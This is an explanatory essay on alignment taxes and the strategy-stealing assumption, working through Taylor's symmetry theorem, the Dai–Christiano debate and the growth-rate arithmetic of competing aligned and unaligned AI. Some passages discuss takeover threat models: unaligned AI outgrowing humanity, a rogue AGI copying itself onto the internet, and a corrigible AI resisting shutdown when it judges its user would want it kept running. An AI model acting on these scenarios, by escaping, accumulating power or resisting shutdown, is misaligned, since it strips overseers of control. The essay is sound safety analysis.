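# Alignment taxes and whether aligned AI can match the strategies of unaligned AI

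## The argument that aligned AI must be able to compete

An alignment tax is the disadvantage of an AI system that does what people want, compared with the best system that does not. It can include extra spending, months of additional development, more computation, or clearly worse performance. People who work on AI safety worry about the size of this tax because AI developers, companies and states compete with one another, and because a misaligned AI system might one day compete with all of them. A side that relies on slower or weaker systems can lose ground year after year, even if it started with nearly all the resources.

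In a sense common in this literature, an AI system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This definition covers the system's aims but not its ability. An assistant who buys apples because he wrongly believes his employer prefers them to oranges is still aligned. An unaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, and it may pursue them very well. An aligned system can therefore still lose badly to an unaligned one, so researchers often discuss whether a system is competitive as well as aligned. A competitive system can do the same tasks as the best rival system about as well, as cheaply and as early.

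### A world split 99 to 1

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) imagined a world in which unaligned AI systems hold 1% of all resources, while humans and the AI systems acting for them hold the other 99%. If humans also kept about 99% of the influence over the long-run future, whatever mistake let the unaligned systems get their 1% would lose about 1% of the future's potential value. The starting shares alone do not guarantee that humans keep that much influence, since a small holding can outgrow a large one.

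The strategy-stealing assumption would justify the hope that aligned AI can compete. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that captures similar flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources and power whose use the holder can decide later, such as money, land, energy, computers or political standing. Flexibility matters because humans have not worked out what they want from the far future, while an AI system with one fixed aim would have nothing to work out. Focusing on flexible influence also narrows the danger to strategies by which a small holding grows. If an AI system that wants paperclips gets a tenth of the world's power and turns all of it into paperclips, humans lose only that tenth, as *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* points out. Most of what helps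 one party's holding grow (earning, investing, inventing) ought to help another's.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of board games. In a symmetric two-player game where an extra move can never hurt, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because if one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy herself. The first player doesn't literally steal anything, but the phrase has confused readers of Christiano's post, and Wei Dai, who argued with him at length in the comments, suggested "strategy matching" instead.

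### Taylor's symmetry argument

The core of Christiano's argument comes from Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. The argument has four steps when applied to the 99 to 1 world.

1. Humans divide their 99% among 99 groups, so that each group holds 1%, exactly what the AI holds.
2. Each group acts as the AI acts, and is *as effective as* the AI in doing so.
3. There are now 100 parties in the same position. Since nothing distinguishes them, each can expect the same final share.
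4. The shares add up to 100%, so each party expects 1%, and the 99 human groups together expect 99%.

Taylor's formal version is a game in which each of n players chooses an action, and the rules then give each player a share of a fixed prize. The shares are non-negative, sum to 1, and may depend on a fact X about the world that the players do not know. The game is symmetric if relabelling the players only relabels the shares, so that it never matters who took an action. Taylor proves that if a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k greater than 1, then given the other side's policy it can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation, whatever X is. Setting k to 100 gives the case above.

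In the proof, the minority picks its actions from some probability distribution. The majority divides into k − 1 blocks, each the size of the minority, and each block independently draws its actions from the same distribution. Any players left over can do anything. By symmetry, each block expects the same share as the minority. These k shares cannot sum to more than 1, so the minority's expected share is at most 1/k, and the majority gets the rest.

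The majority does not need a good guess about X, so humans would not have to know in advance which resources will matter. The majority also does not need to be better organised than its opponent. Taylor raised this point because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so it is implausible that the large group could keep a shared plan secret. Her blocks act independently, so each needs only as much internal coordination as the minority already has.

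The guarantee is only an average, however. If the winner takes everything, an expected share of 99% means a 1 in 100 chance that the unaligned AI ends up with the whole future. The guarantee also applies only to majorities. Taylor gives a game in which everyone names a number from 1 to k and the players who named the most popular number split the prize. A majority that agrees on one random number always wins, and an outsider has a 1 in k chance of guessing it, so with a large k the minority gets almost nothing. If unaligned AI systems had started with most of the world's resources, the theorem would guarantee humans nothing. By the same logic, 99% may be only a minimum when humans are the majority, because a majority can sometimes stop its rival outright, by force or by law, rather than just match it.

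When the group sizes do not divide evenly, a coalition with close to two thirds of the players may be unable to get more than half of the prize, as a commenter on Taylor's post noted. A five-player game shows how something like this can happen. Each player picks red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, which the smaller group splits. Two allies who pick one of each colour always come out ahead. The best the other three can do is split two and one, and they still lose half a dollar between them. If the payoffs are rescaled to sum to 1, these three get half the prize despite being 60% of the players, because one pair among them can copy the two allies but the third player gets nothing. The problem disappears at 99 to 1, where the division is exact.

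### The words "as effective as"

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. In the theorem, this step is the symmetry condition, which makes an action worth the same whoever takes it. For the argument to hold in the real world, AI systems working for humans must get as much out of a given stock of money, chips and land as those working against them. If they do not, the 100 parties are no longer in the same position, step 3 fails, and we can infer very little about the final share from the starting share of 99%.

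The effect on humans' share depends on whether the human groups suffer a single setback or keep growing more slowly than the AI. If a single setback leaves each group with half of what the AI has, and everyone grows at the same pace afterwards, humans hold 49.5 parts to the AI's 1, or 98%. They have lost half their resources, but their share has fallen by only about one percentage point. Slower growth does more damage. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* uses the example of a rival fund that triples its money every year while yours doubles. Starting from 99 to 1, the ratio of human to AI resources shrinks by a third each year. The unaligned side overtakes the human side in the twelfth year, and after 23 years humans hold less than 1%, even though nobody has taken anything from them and they are millions of times richer than when they began. These growth rates are unrealistic, but any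 gap in growth has the same effect if it lasts long enough.

Another worry about step 2, which Taylor thought was a major problem, is that "acting as the AI acts" may not be possible. In her game an action means the same thing for every player, but in reality the way to gain resources depends on an agent's location and what it already has. A policy would have to be something like a method for turning an agent's own circumstances into a plan, and she did not think it was obvious how to infer such a method from another agent's behaviour. Dai raised a related concern in the comments on Christiano's post, that an unaligned AI might follow a long-term strategy that humans and their AI systems cannot observe or cannot understand.

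Christiano answered that the aligned AI would find its strategy by whatever procedure its rival had used, including anything the rival might discover about how to acquire influence, rather than by watching the rival and copying it. In the worst case, where it understands nothing about its user's wishes, it should still do no worse than to look for a strategy that is useful for many different long-term goals. This solves the spying problem, but it requires the aligned system to be as good a strategist as the unaligned one. Christiano accepts this requirement, writing that a procedure that works just as well as the unaligned AI's is "what alignment is supposed to give you". Equal effectiveness was a premise of the argument, and it has now become part of what counts as solving alignment. A system that only meets the earlier definition, by trying to do what its user wants, would not be enough.

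Dai doubted that anyone could meet that specification. Christiano's aligned systems were meant to be corrigible, which roughly means that they leave people in control and able to correct them. Dai argued that a system that defers to people will also defer to their mistakes, so it will do worse than one that plans far ahead without asking, especially if unaligned systems are there to exploit those mistakes. Christiano replied that he meant deference to something closer to an instruction to make money and then make sure that the owner stays in control of it, rather than to instructions as narrow as "start a car company". They discussed this over many comments without settling it, partly because they kept finding that they meant different things by "short-term preferences". If Dai is right, the property that makes these systems safe also creates some alignment tax, which better engineering can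 reduce but not eliminate.

### No tax, maximum tax and the cases between

*Alignment Tax*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the online forum that hosted much of this debate, describes two extremes. If there is no tax, aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one, and as far as the tax is concerned, the 99 groups are as effective as the AI. The other extreme is the maximum tax, where, according to *what is an alignment tax*, an aligned system would take forever to develop, need infinite computing power, or be completely useless. People would then have to choose between unaligned AI and no AI. If unaligned systems were already loose, the 99 groups would face them without comparable AI of their own, and step 2 would be false.

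The alignment tax could be negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* raises the possibility that alignment work makes systems more capable, in which case developers would want it for selfish reasons. According to LessWrong, the tax probably falls somewhere between zero and the maximum, and most of the disagreement is about that range.

Only the cases between these extremes need calculation, because "a 10% tax" could mean different things. It could be a one-off loss of a tenth of one's resources, which is barely noticeable with a 99-to-1 lead, or growth that is a tenth slower for as long as the contest lasts, which can be ruinous. It could also be a late start. Jan Leike, then leading alignment work at OpenAI, separated taxes on performance, development and time to deployment in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. To judge a tax, one has to know what the system loses, for how long,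 and how large humanity's lead was at the start. The answer also affects what to do. According to the EA Forum's entry on the subject, Christiano's view is that people can either find ways to pay the tax, through persuasion or coordination, or reduce it by favouring algorithms that are easier to align.

### Eleven ways to fail

Christiano called his assumption not really true but a good enough approximation, and he listed eleven ways it could fail. Failed alignment comes first, and in the comments he described it as the failure most salient to him. Step 2 shows why. If people cannot build AI systems that work for them as well as unaligned systems work for themselves, the unaligned side will think better, and every other strategy depends on thinking.

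In a comment on the post, Lukas Finnveden sorted most of the eleven under a few causes. One is that some aims are easier to pursue than others. It is easier to build an AI system or an institution around a goal if someone can check whether it has been achieved, and easier to coordinate around a simple goal than a complicated one. This disadvantages human values even if nobody makes a technical blunder. Another cause is that Taylor's game has a fixed prize, whereas in the real world the total can shrink. A party that cares less about destruction can therefore threaten it as a bargaining tool, and a small party can leave a large one to spend resources on things that benefit both, such as avoiding extinction. Lastly, humans want to stay alive and sane as well as gain influence, and an AI system bent on expansion can ignore those other aims.

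Only the first of these causes is an alignment tax in the strict sense. The others matter because they can favor unaligned AI even when the tax is zero. Christiano added during the discussion that people might also hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. That would change the 99 to 1 split itself, and a theorem about what a majority can do with its share does not rule out the majority giving it away.

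Christiano judges the assumption "good enough" as a premise, but he offers no measurement to support this. He told Dai that he meant it as something to grant for the sake of argument, so that a researcher could defend an AI design by saying it would lead to an acceptable outcome under the strategy-stealing assumption. This is a much weaker claim than a forecast that humans will keep 99% of anything. Dai thought the assumption worked better as a goal, which would be to make it true, and he named two conditions for adopting that goal. Matching the strategies of unaligned AI must get people most of what they really want, since influence is worth little to those who use it badly, and it must not be too hard to do. If either condition fails, he wrote, it would make more sense to seek a lead large enough to keep unaligned AI from arising at all, or to get the world's governments to prevent it together.

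## How lower speed, higher cost and weaker capability prevent imitation

To match a rival's strategy, a party has to think of that strategy or an equally good one, and then carry it out. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, separated these two requirements in *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*. An aligned AI that is slower, more expensive or less capable than its rival can fail at either one, leaving the human groups in the 99 to 1 world less effective than the AI they face.

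### Thinking of a strategy and carrying it out

In Xu's example, a hedge fund accidentally hands a tenth of its money to a competitor. Following Taylor's argument, it splits the rest into nine equal funds that are meant to copy the competitor. But hedge funds guard their methods, so the nine may never find out what to copy. Even if they learn that the competitor makes its money by training a machine-learning model on historical financial data, they can't do the same without competent engineers.

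AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a purer case of the second failure. Part of its strength comes from tree search, which plays out a vast number of possible continuations before choosing a move. A person can understand this method but not use it, because she lacks the computing power and working through the same tree by hand would take longer than any opponent would wait. Seeing the whole board and every stone AlphaGo plays doesn't help her, and copying its moves would always leave her one move behind.

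Knowledge and skill can partly substitute for each other. A fund without engineers gains almost nothing from hearing that its competitor trains a large model, but it could run the strategy if it had the competitor's source code and exact data. A brilliant fund may need no instruction beyond "do the best thing to make money". Xu thinks interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside AI systems, could be useful here because people who understood a system's strategies in enough detail could use them for their own ends.

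Christiano's version of strategy-stealing relies on skill, like the brilliant fund, because his aligned AI searches for strategies itself instead of watching its rival. Dai objected that the aligned AI cannot run exactly the same search as its rival, because the unaligned AI plans towards a final goal of its own and an AI that serves its user has no such goal. Christiano agreed that the aligned AI would look for flexible influence directly. He wrote that the strategy-stealing assumption is that good plans for long-term impact can be translated into plans for gaining flexible influence.

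An aligned system that searches fewer options than its rival, or looks less far ahead, will settle on worse plans. A system that needs a month to do what its rival does in a day will also settle on worse plans, because the opportunity may have gone by then. Both disadvantages apply even if the rival hides nothing.

A party may also refuse to copy a strategy that it could carry out. Dai suggested that the best way to gain resources might involve running huge numbers of computations that suffer, and that an unaligned AI might choose such a method because humans would not copy it. Christiano was unsure whether that was possible. For a related problem, Xu proposed copying at a lower level. Humans have no use for a plan to kill all humans, but they might be able to use the patterns of thought that let an AI system come up with one.

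In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, Dai later described a game in which two players have identical abilities but one still surrenders. At most one player can win. Player A values her own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and a world where both lose at 0. B values his own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first. She can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives her a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. If she passes, B gets the same three options, and if both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

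The game is solved backwards, starting with B's choice. B would press, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than the 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 he expects from passing. Knowing this, A expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 if she passes, 1.8 if she presses and 2 if she surrenders. So she surrenders, and B wins without taking any risk. The game has no alignment tax, since the button works equally well for both players. A loses because she minds mutual ruin more than B does. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that once alignment is almost completely solved, people who care mainly about the long run are really in something close to a contest over a fixed prize. Dai disagreed, pointing to wars and to wasteful races for space.

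### Performance, cost and date

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) divides an AI system's competitiveness into three parts. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as rival systems, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if its developers can finish it not much later than rival systems are finished. All three matter in most contests, but their relative importance varies widely, which Kokotajlo illustrates with three invented scenarios.

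One scenario is a decade-long struggle between powerful factions, fought mostly with propaganda, alliances and betrayals. The more far-sighted faction gradually overtakes a richer but more dysfunctional one. Everyone wants the most capable AI advisers, and hardly anyone cares what they cost. Poor performance blocks imitation most directly here. If an aligned adviser cannot recognize that a rival's treaty offer is a trap, running more copies of it may only produce more bad advice. A human group could have a hundred times its rival's budget and still be unable to use the rival's strategy.

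If an aligned AI costs more to run, the aligned side can use the same strategy, but only on a smaller scale. Suppose an unaligned AI gains influence by running a million copies of itself as engineers and traders. A human group with the same budget and an equally clever system that costs twice as much to run can afford half a million copies. Kokotajlo describes a scenario for this kind of competition in which the economy speeds up over several decades while billions of AI agents take over most of the work. No single party is in charge, and the values of the most successful designs shape the future, so quality and price together decide the outcome and a head start matters little.

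Delay matters when a strategy works only for whoever uses it first. Kokotajlo imagined a level of performance at which an AI system begins to improve itself very rapidly, giving its owners enough of an advantage to control the future. In that scenario, a project whose system is twice as capable and half as expensive as its rival's, but takes 100 days longer to build, loses even if its designers know exactly what their rival did.

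The same safety technique can therefore look good in one contest and hopeless in another. Kokotajlo guessed that training AI systems to have human values would barely reduce quality or raise the price but would take a long time to get right, which would suit the slow economic takeover. He thought iterated distillation and amplification, which starts by training AI systems to imitate people and then scales them up, was likely to arrive sooner but be weaker and more expensive. Those defects would hardly matter in the race to rapid self-improvement, as long as the system passed the threshold. AI systems designed to avoid having large effects on the world might do well in ordinary business but would make poor advisers to a head of state. He called these judgements "mere hot takes", and he described the techniques in only a few lines. Still, the examples show why a single figure for the alignment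 tax would be hard to use without knowing what kind of contest it applies to.

Kokotajlo also worried, more generally, that at least one unaligned AI will cut ethical corners that aligned systems won't, and that this will probably make it cheaper or better at its work. The advantage may be small, but it matters more the longer the contest lasts, because many designs have time to appear and minor differences in cost have time to outweigh luck. A very short contest is also dangerous, because nobody may have time to align anything. He tentatively hoped for a contest of intermediate length.

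### Leike's taxes and Hubinger's two tests

Leike's classification in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* is close to Kokotajlo's but divides the costs differently. The performance tax is how much worse an aligned model does at a task than its unaligned counterpart. The development tax is the effort and money spent aligning the model, including researchers' time, computation and payments to people who give feedback. The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to get from a pretrained model to a sufficiently aligned one.

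Leike also proposed a way to convert lost performance into money. If the aligned model needs T% more computation at runtime to match the unaligned one, the tax is T%. A model that must always make two attempts and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike put the tax at 40% for a model that needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, but by his own definition it should be 30%, because the user would have paid for one of the four attempts anyway.

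This conversion puts Kokotajlo's performance and cost on one scale, but it works only when extra computation can recover what the model lost. Picking the best of several attempts helps only if the model sometimes produces a good answer, and the Go player without tree search never does. No finite percentage can express the tax in such a case, and a figure like 40% or 400% would hide that the aligned side cannot do the task.

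Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) compared eleven designs on competitiveness as well as alignment. A design is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing the whole lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system could do the work people want advanced AI to do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) renamed the first test "implementation competitiveness", kept the name of the second, and related both to the alignment tax. Hubinger wanted designs to be competitive because doing nothing is also very safe but doesn't prevent whatever would have happened otherwise.

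Hubinger measured training costs against a developer's lead, so the size of a tolerable tax depends on the developer. One that is a year ahead may be able to tolerate six extra months, while the same delay may be fatal for one that is only two months ahead. One of his designs trains an agent by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards, in a complicated environment that encourages cooperation. This could be far more expensive than training a language model to predict text. But he noted that if predicting text turns out to be insufficient for anything powerful, the language model is not a real alternative, and its cost can't be used to measure the tax.

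### Level, rate and delay taxes

Sorting alignment taxes by their effect on growth helps show what happens to humanity's share of resources over time, which none of these classifications does directly. A level tax is a one-off loss of resources or output that leaves the later growth rate unchanged. A rate tax lowers the growth rate for as long as it lasts, and a delay tax makes the aligned side start later than its rival. The table gives a rough translation.

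| Disadvantage of the aligned system | Kokotajlo | Leike | Hubinger | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work less well | Performance | Performance tax | Performance competitiveness | Rate tax if growth depends on that work, otherwise a level tax |
| Costs more to run | Cost | Performance tax, measured in computation | Closest to performance competitiveness | Usually a rate tax |
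| Costs more to build | Cost | Development tax | Training competitiveness | Level tax if paid once, rate tax if it takes a share of every new budget |
| Arrives later | Date | Time-to-deployment tax | Training competitiveness | Delay tax if it happens once, rate tax if the lateness accumulates |

Whether lower performance acts as a rate tax or a level tax depends largely on the conditions in the last column. Suppose both sides reinvest everything they earn, and the unaligned side earns 20% a year on its holdings. If the aligned side gets 10% less out of the same chips, land and money, it earns 18%. This is a rate tax of two percentage points, and the gap widens every year. If instead all growth comes from inventions that both sides can use at once, the aligned side still produces 10% less than it could, but its output grows as fast as its rival's, so the tax is only a level tax.

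Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a model, because its customers can easily switch to a competitor. If they do, the company has less revenue to spend on its next model. The same tax might hardly matter for AI systems that do alignment research, which Leike hoped developers would share freely. He thought a performance tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable for this purpose, depending on how much work there is to do.

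Leike's reasoning about development costs depends on whether developers have to solve alignment once or repeatedly. If one method could align AI systems of any capability, finding it would be a one-off expense. Humanity would only need to be able to raise the money in time, and lowering the tax further would merely save money. If every generation of AI needs new work, the expense returns. In Leike's example, the alignment work for a new system would cost 1% of its development budget before any tax, and a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%. That seems bearable if, as he stipulated, the performance tax on the next generation is not much higher than on the present one. Otherwise taxes compound from one generation to the next.

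Delays can build up in the same way. Suppose an unaligned generation takes 12 months to develop and an aligned one takes 15, and work on each generation can't begin until the previous one is ready, perhaps because the previous one does much of the work. The aligned side then reaches its fourth generation a year late and its eighth two years late, so it progresses at 80% of its rival's speed. If developers can align one generation while they are already building the next, the aligned side stays three months behind, which is an ordinary delay tax.

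Leike gave a reason to expect the worse case at least some of the time. Developers can speed up a familiar alignment procedure by reusing data and code, but at some point the procedure will stop working on more capable models, for instance when people can no longer judge the models' answers without help. Developers then have to wait for a new method before they can align the next generation.

### Whether an AI that defers to people can compete

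Christiano had described an AI system that pursues the kinds of resources its user considers valuable. Dai, who was worried about this deference, asked what would happen if the user overlooked one. These resources include strategic locations, reputations and technologies that take years to develop, and people can easily misjudge any of them.

Christiano replied that the user doesn't have to work out which resources matter. If she expects other agents' resources to prove more useful than those her own AI is gathering, her AI would do better by her own standards to gather what they gather. Dai answered with the example of a person playing chess against a superhuman program, who may know that the program is getting the better position but not which move would fix that. He could hand every decision to a program of his own that plays to win, but that program would no longer defer to his ideas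 about how to win. Christiano had already warned that he would have little time to continue, and he did not reply to the chess example.

Christiano gave a fuller answer in another branch of the discussion. He meant that the AI defers to the user's preferences on reflection, roughly what she would want after thinking the matter through in a suitable way, which may differ from what she would say if asked now. He pointed out that a user may be unable to tell whether she is in control of a situation, so a preference for staying in control makes little sense if it is judged only by her present impression. On this reading, the chess player's AI can make moves he doesn't understand, as long as he would approve of them on reflection.

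The phrase "short-term preferences" had obscured this. Issa Rice, another participant, counted six possible meanings of "short" and "long" in the discussion, including how far into the future a preference extends and how much thought has gone into it. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, wondered whether an AI serving short-term preferences would feed people sweets and ignore their health. Christiano explained that he meant preferences about things like control, knowledge and gaining resources in the near future, and that people rank those partly by their later consequences.

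The answer also needs a way to train an AI on judgements better than the user's own. Christiano proposed iterated distillation and amplification, in which developers give a person AI assistants to help her judge proposals, then train a new system to imitate the assisted person or to win her approval. The new system becomes an assistant in the next round. A single round is not supposed to produce a system more capable than its overseer, the person with her assistants, but the overseer improves from round to round. The final deployed AI learns from an even smarter one, whose valuations of resources, Christiano claimed, would reflect all the information that unaligned AI systems have about which resources are useful.

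Dai distinguished between understanding a plan and evaluating it. An AI that acts only in ways people can understand cannot use a superhuman strategy. But people might be able to evaluate a plan with the help of other AI systems, without understanding all of it. If they can, the AI could use plans that its user would never have found or understood. Dai guessed that Christiano had something like this in mind when he argued that a corrigible AI could be competitive, although Christiano did not use the terms that way.

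Dai then asked whether such an AI would still be safe in the way people had wanted. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had wanted corrigibility to ensure that someone could always shut an AI down. Dai thought the AI would resist shutdown if it concluded, correctly or not, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano replied that an AI serving its user's preferences on reflection is corrigible only if those preferences include wanting it to be. He added that developers might want to enforce corrigibility in every case, for robustness, even where the user would on reflection prefer otherwise. He did not say what they would give up by doing so. It would probably bring back some of the tax, because an AI that must obey a mistaken order loses whatever it could have gained by ignoring it.

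Dai and Christiano agreed more about what the words meant than about whether the scheme would work. Dai noted that the AI would have to learn the right way to reflect on a person's behalf and model the right person, and he had seen no argument that either was easy. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and said the scheme seemed most likely to fail on this point. No one showed that people with AI assistants can judge plans as well as an unaligned AI can.

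Hubinger's later assessment of imitative amplification, a version of Christiano's method, makes this last problem more concrete. With unlimited training, the method would produce something equivalent to an enormous tree of people consulting one another. If people can always break a task that is too hard for them into easier ones, the tree should be able to do whatever work we want from advanced AI. If some of that work needs flashes of insight that the tree cannot reproduce, the method won't perform well enough. Hubinger left open which is true. The disadvantage of deferring to people depends on the same question. People can spend time and computation checking a strategy piece by piece, but if it can't be checked that way, they have to do without it or adopt it unchecked.

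## How a gap in growth rates changes shares of resources

An aligned side that can't fully match its rival's strategies may still grow, but more slowly. The effect depends on the size of the gap between the two growth rates and how long it lasts. The arithmetic is the same as for two savings accounts with different interest rates. The results are hard to guess because humanity's share of resources barely changes for a long time and then falls quickly.

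### The odds formula

Suppose the aligned side's resources grow by 2% a year and the unaligned side's by 3%. Each year, the odds (the aligned side's resources divided by the unaligned side's) are multiplied by 1.02/1.03, so they fall by about 1%.

The general formula is easier to write with continuous compounding, where anything that grows at a rate r multiplies by e^(r × t) in t years. Call the aligned side's rate a and the unaligned side's rate u. Starting from 99 to 1, the aligned side has 99 × e^(a × t) after t years and the unaligned side has e^(u × t). Dividing the first by the second gives

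odds after t years = 99 × e^(−gap × t)

where the gap is u − a. For any other starting point, the starting odds replace the 99.

Population geneticists use the same formula for competing strains of an organism. Chevin (2010) explains in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* that the ratio of mutants to the original type changes exponentially if selection does not depend on crowding and the two types do not affect each other. The mutants' share then follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* applies the formula to cancer cell lines, using their separate growth rates to predict how fast one should gain on the other.

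The two sides have equal shares after t = ln(99)/gap years, where ln(99) is about 4.6. That is about 460 years if the gap is one percentage point a year, and about 46 years if it is ten.

| Years, gap of 1 point | Years, gap of 10 points | Odds | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 10 | 36 to 1 | 97.3% |
| 200 | 20 | 13 to 1 | 93.1% |
| 300 | 30 | 4.9 to 1 | 83.1% |
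| 400 | 40 | 1.8 to 1 | 64.5% |
| 460 | 46 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 600 | 60 | 0.25 to 1 | 19.7% |
| 920 | 92 | 0.01 to 1 | 1% |

With a one-point gap, the human share of the total falls by less than two percentage points in the first century, but by 24 in the century after year 400. The decline is visible much earlier in the odds, which fall from 99 to 13 by year 200. Humans would still have 93% of everything at that point, so someone who watched only the share could easily conclude that the tax was harmless.

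Only the difference between the growth rates matters in the formula. An aligned side growing at 2% while its rival grows at 3% loses share exactly as fast as one growing at 30% against 31%. Aligned AI therefore cannot improve its odds by making everybody richer. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) makes this point about natural selection among AI lineages (families of AI systems that share weights and infrastructure). In its model, an aligned system spends some of its resources on serving humans, while a self-directed one spends everything on its own replication. If the service makes humans better able to support AI in general, the self-directed lineages benefit too, but only the aligned lineage spends resources on providing it.

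### Counting in doublings

It is awkward to state an alignment tax as "one percentage point a year", because the same handicap can produce different gaps in yearly returns. An aligned side that is 10% less productive than its rival earns 18% a year when the rival earns 20%, a gap of two points. If better technology lets the rival earn 40%, the aligned side earns 36%, and the gap is four points.

It is more natural to write the tax as a fraction. Let a rate tax T reduce the aligned side's growth rate to (1 − T) times its rival's, and let n be the number of times the rival has doubled its resources. The rival has then grown by a factor of 2^n and the aligned side by a factor of 2^((1 − T) × n). Dividing again gives

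odds after n doublings = starting odds ÷ 2^(T × n)

With T at 10%, the odds halve with every ten doublings by the rival. After 30 doublings they have fallen from 99 to about 12.4, and humans hold 92.5% of resources. The two sides are level after about 66 doublings. After 100, the odds are just under 0.1, and humans hold 9%.

The formula depends on how much the rival grows, not on how long that growth takes. If the rival grows at a steady 3% a year, it doubles about every 23 years, and a 10% rate tax takes around 1,500 years to bring the sides level. This takes 66 years if the rival doubles every year, and five and a half years if it doubles every month. In all three cases the rival grows by the same factor, roughly 9 × 10^19. Forecasts of how fast AI will speed up the economy therefore affect only when the sides become level. To judge whether a 10% rate tax is dangerous, one needs to estimate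 how much growth is still to come, which depends partly on physical limits.

This holds only if T stays the same when growth speeds up, as it should if aligned systems are only somewhat less productive. A safety check that always takes three months would span more doublings in a faster economy, so a late start has to be analyzed separately.

In the paper, Chevin mainly criticizes experimenters who report only the ratio of two strains' growth rates, because how quickly one strain replaces the other per hour or per day depends on the difference between the rates. To get the speed per generation in organisms that reproduce by splitting in two, experimenters also have to multiply by ln 2, about 0.69. Chevin calculates that omitting this step overstates the strength of selection by a factor of 1.44. The same mistake is easy to make with alignment taxes. Someone who used e^(T × n) instead of 2^(T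 × n) would expect parity after 46 doublings of the rival instead of the correct 66. *The fitness cost and benefit of phase‐separated protein deposits* avoids the problem by writing the whole formula in powers of two.

At the other end of the scale, T can be as high as 100%, which means that the aligned side doesn't grow at all. If it starts with a lead of 99 to 1, humanity still keeps its majority of resources until the unaligned side has grown 99-fold, which takes 6.6 doublings. This assumes that the unaligned side can't take resources from the aligned side.

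### Losing something once

A level tax divides the odds once, and they then stay constant however long growth continues. So if humanity starts with a 99% share, a one-off loss of half its resources lowers that share only to 98%, and a loss of 90% lowers it to 90.8%. Humanity would have to lose almost 99% of its resources for the two sides to be equal.

A 10% level tax reduces humanity's share of resources from 99% to 98.9%, whereas a 10% rate tax reduces it to 9% after 100 doublings. The level tax is worse at first because it takes effect at once, while the rate tax needs about one and a half doublings to reduce the share by as much.

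In practice it may be hard to tell which kind of tax a developer faces. A one-off loss of half the aligned side's resources reduces its share as much as ten doublings under a 10% rate tax. If such a loss recurs every ten doublings, the long-run effect is the same as that of the rate tax. A developer who classifies a tax as a level tax is predicting that the loss won't recur, and has little evidence for that after aligning only one generation of AI systems.

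### Doubling against tripling

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes an investor with $100 who accidentally gives half to a competing firm, leaving each with $50. The firm then triples its money every year, while the investor doubles hers.

| Year | Investor | Competing firm | Investor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | $50 | 50% |
| 1 | $100 | $150 | 40% |
| 2 | $200 | $450 | 31% |
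| 3 | $400 | $1,350 | 23% |
| 5 | $1,600 | $12,150 | 12% |
| 10 | $51,200 | $2,952,450 | 1.7% |

Her share falls below 1% in the twelfth year, although she ends that year with more than $200,000. If she had started with a lead of 99 to 1, her share would have taken only about eleven years longer to fall below 1%.

The rate tax T in this example is about 37%. The investor's money grows by 100% a year and the firm's by 200%. Because growth compounds, T has to be calculated from the continuous rates, ln 2 and ln 3, and the first is about 63% of the second. Comparing the annual percentages instead would give a T of 50%. The two methods give nearly the same answer at returns of a few percent a year, but the difference can be large over longer periods or at higher returns, and it caused some confusion about another investment example.

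### The rogue employee of a hedge fund

Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, question parts of a common story about AI catastrophe. In the story, a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars to train Alice, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do most of the work people can do. Alice copies itself onto the internet, faces no alignment tax, outcompetes Alpha and takes over the world. Xu and Shulman argue that the alignment tax would have to be very large for Alice to end up with much of the world, because Alpha would start with between a hundred and a million times as many resources as the escaped copy.

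They illustrated the difficulty with a trillion-dollar hedge fund and an employee who goes rogue with $100 million, a ten-thousandth as much. They wrote that the employee would need 13 years to catch up, even if unethical methods gave "a 2x higher yearly growth rate".

Thirteen years is correct if the employee's fortune doubles relative to the fund's every year, since 2^13.3 is about 10,000. But if the fund earns an ordinary 5%, the employee would have to earn 110% a year for this to happen. A reader called Hoagy commented that catching up would take 189 years if the fund earns 5% and the employee 10%. The correct figure is slightly higher, about 198 years, because the employee gains about 4.8% a year on the fund (1.10/1.05) rather than the 5% Hoagy used.

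The figures of 13 and 189 years both come from the number of times the fund must double before the employee draws level. Suppose the employee's continuous growth rate is twice the fund's, so that T is 50%. The employee then draws level when the fund has doubled 13.3 times, whatever the returns are. A fund that doubles every year reaches that point in about 13 years, while the employee's money quadruples every year. A fund that earns 5% a year takes about 14 years to double and reaches that point in 189 years, with the employee earning 10.25%. The same relative advantage can therefore look alarming or negligible, depending on how fast the fund grows.

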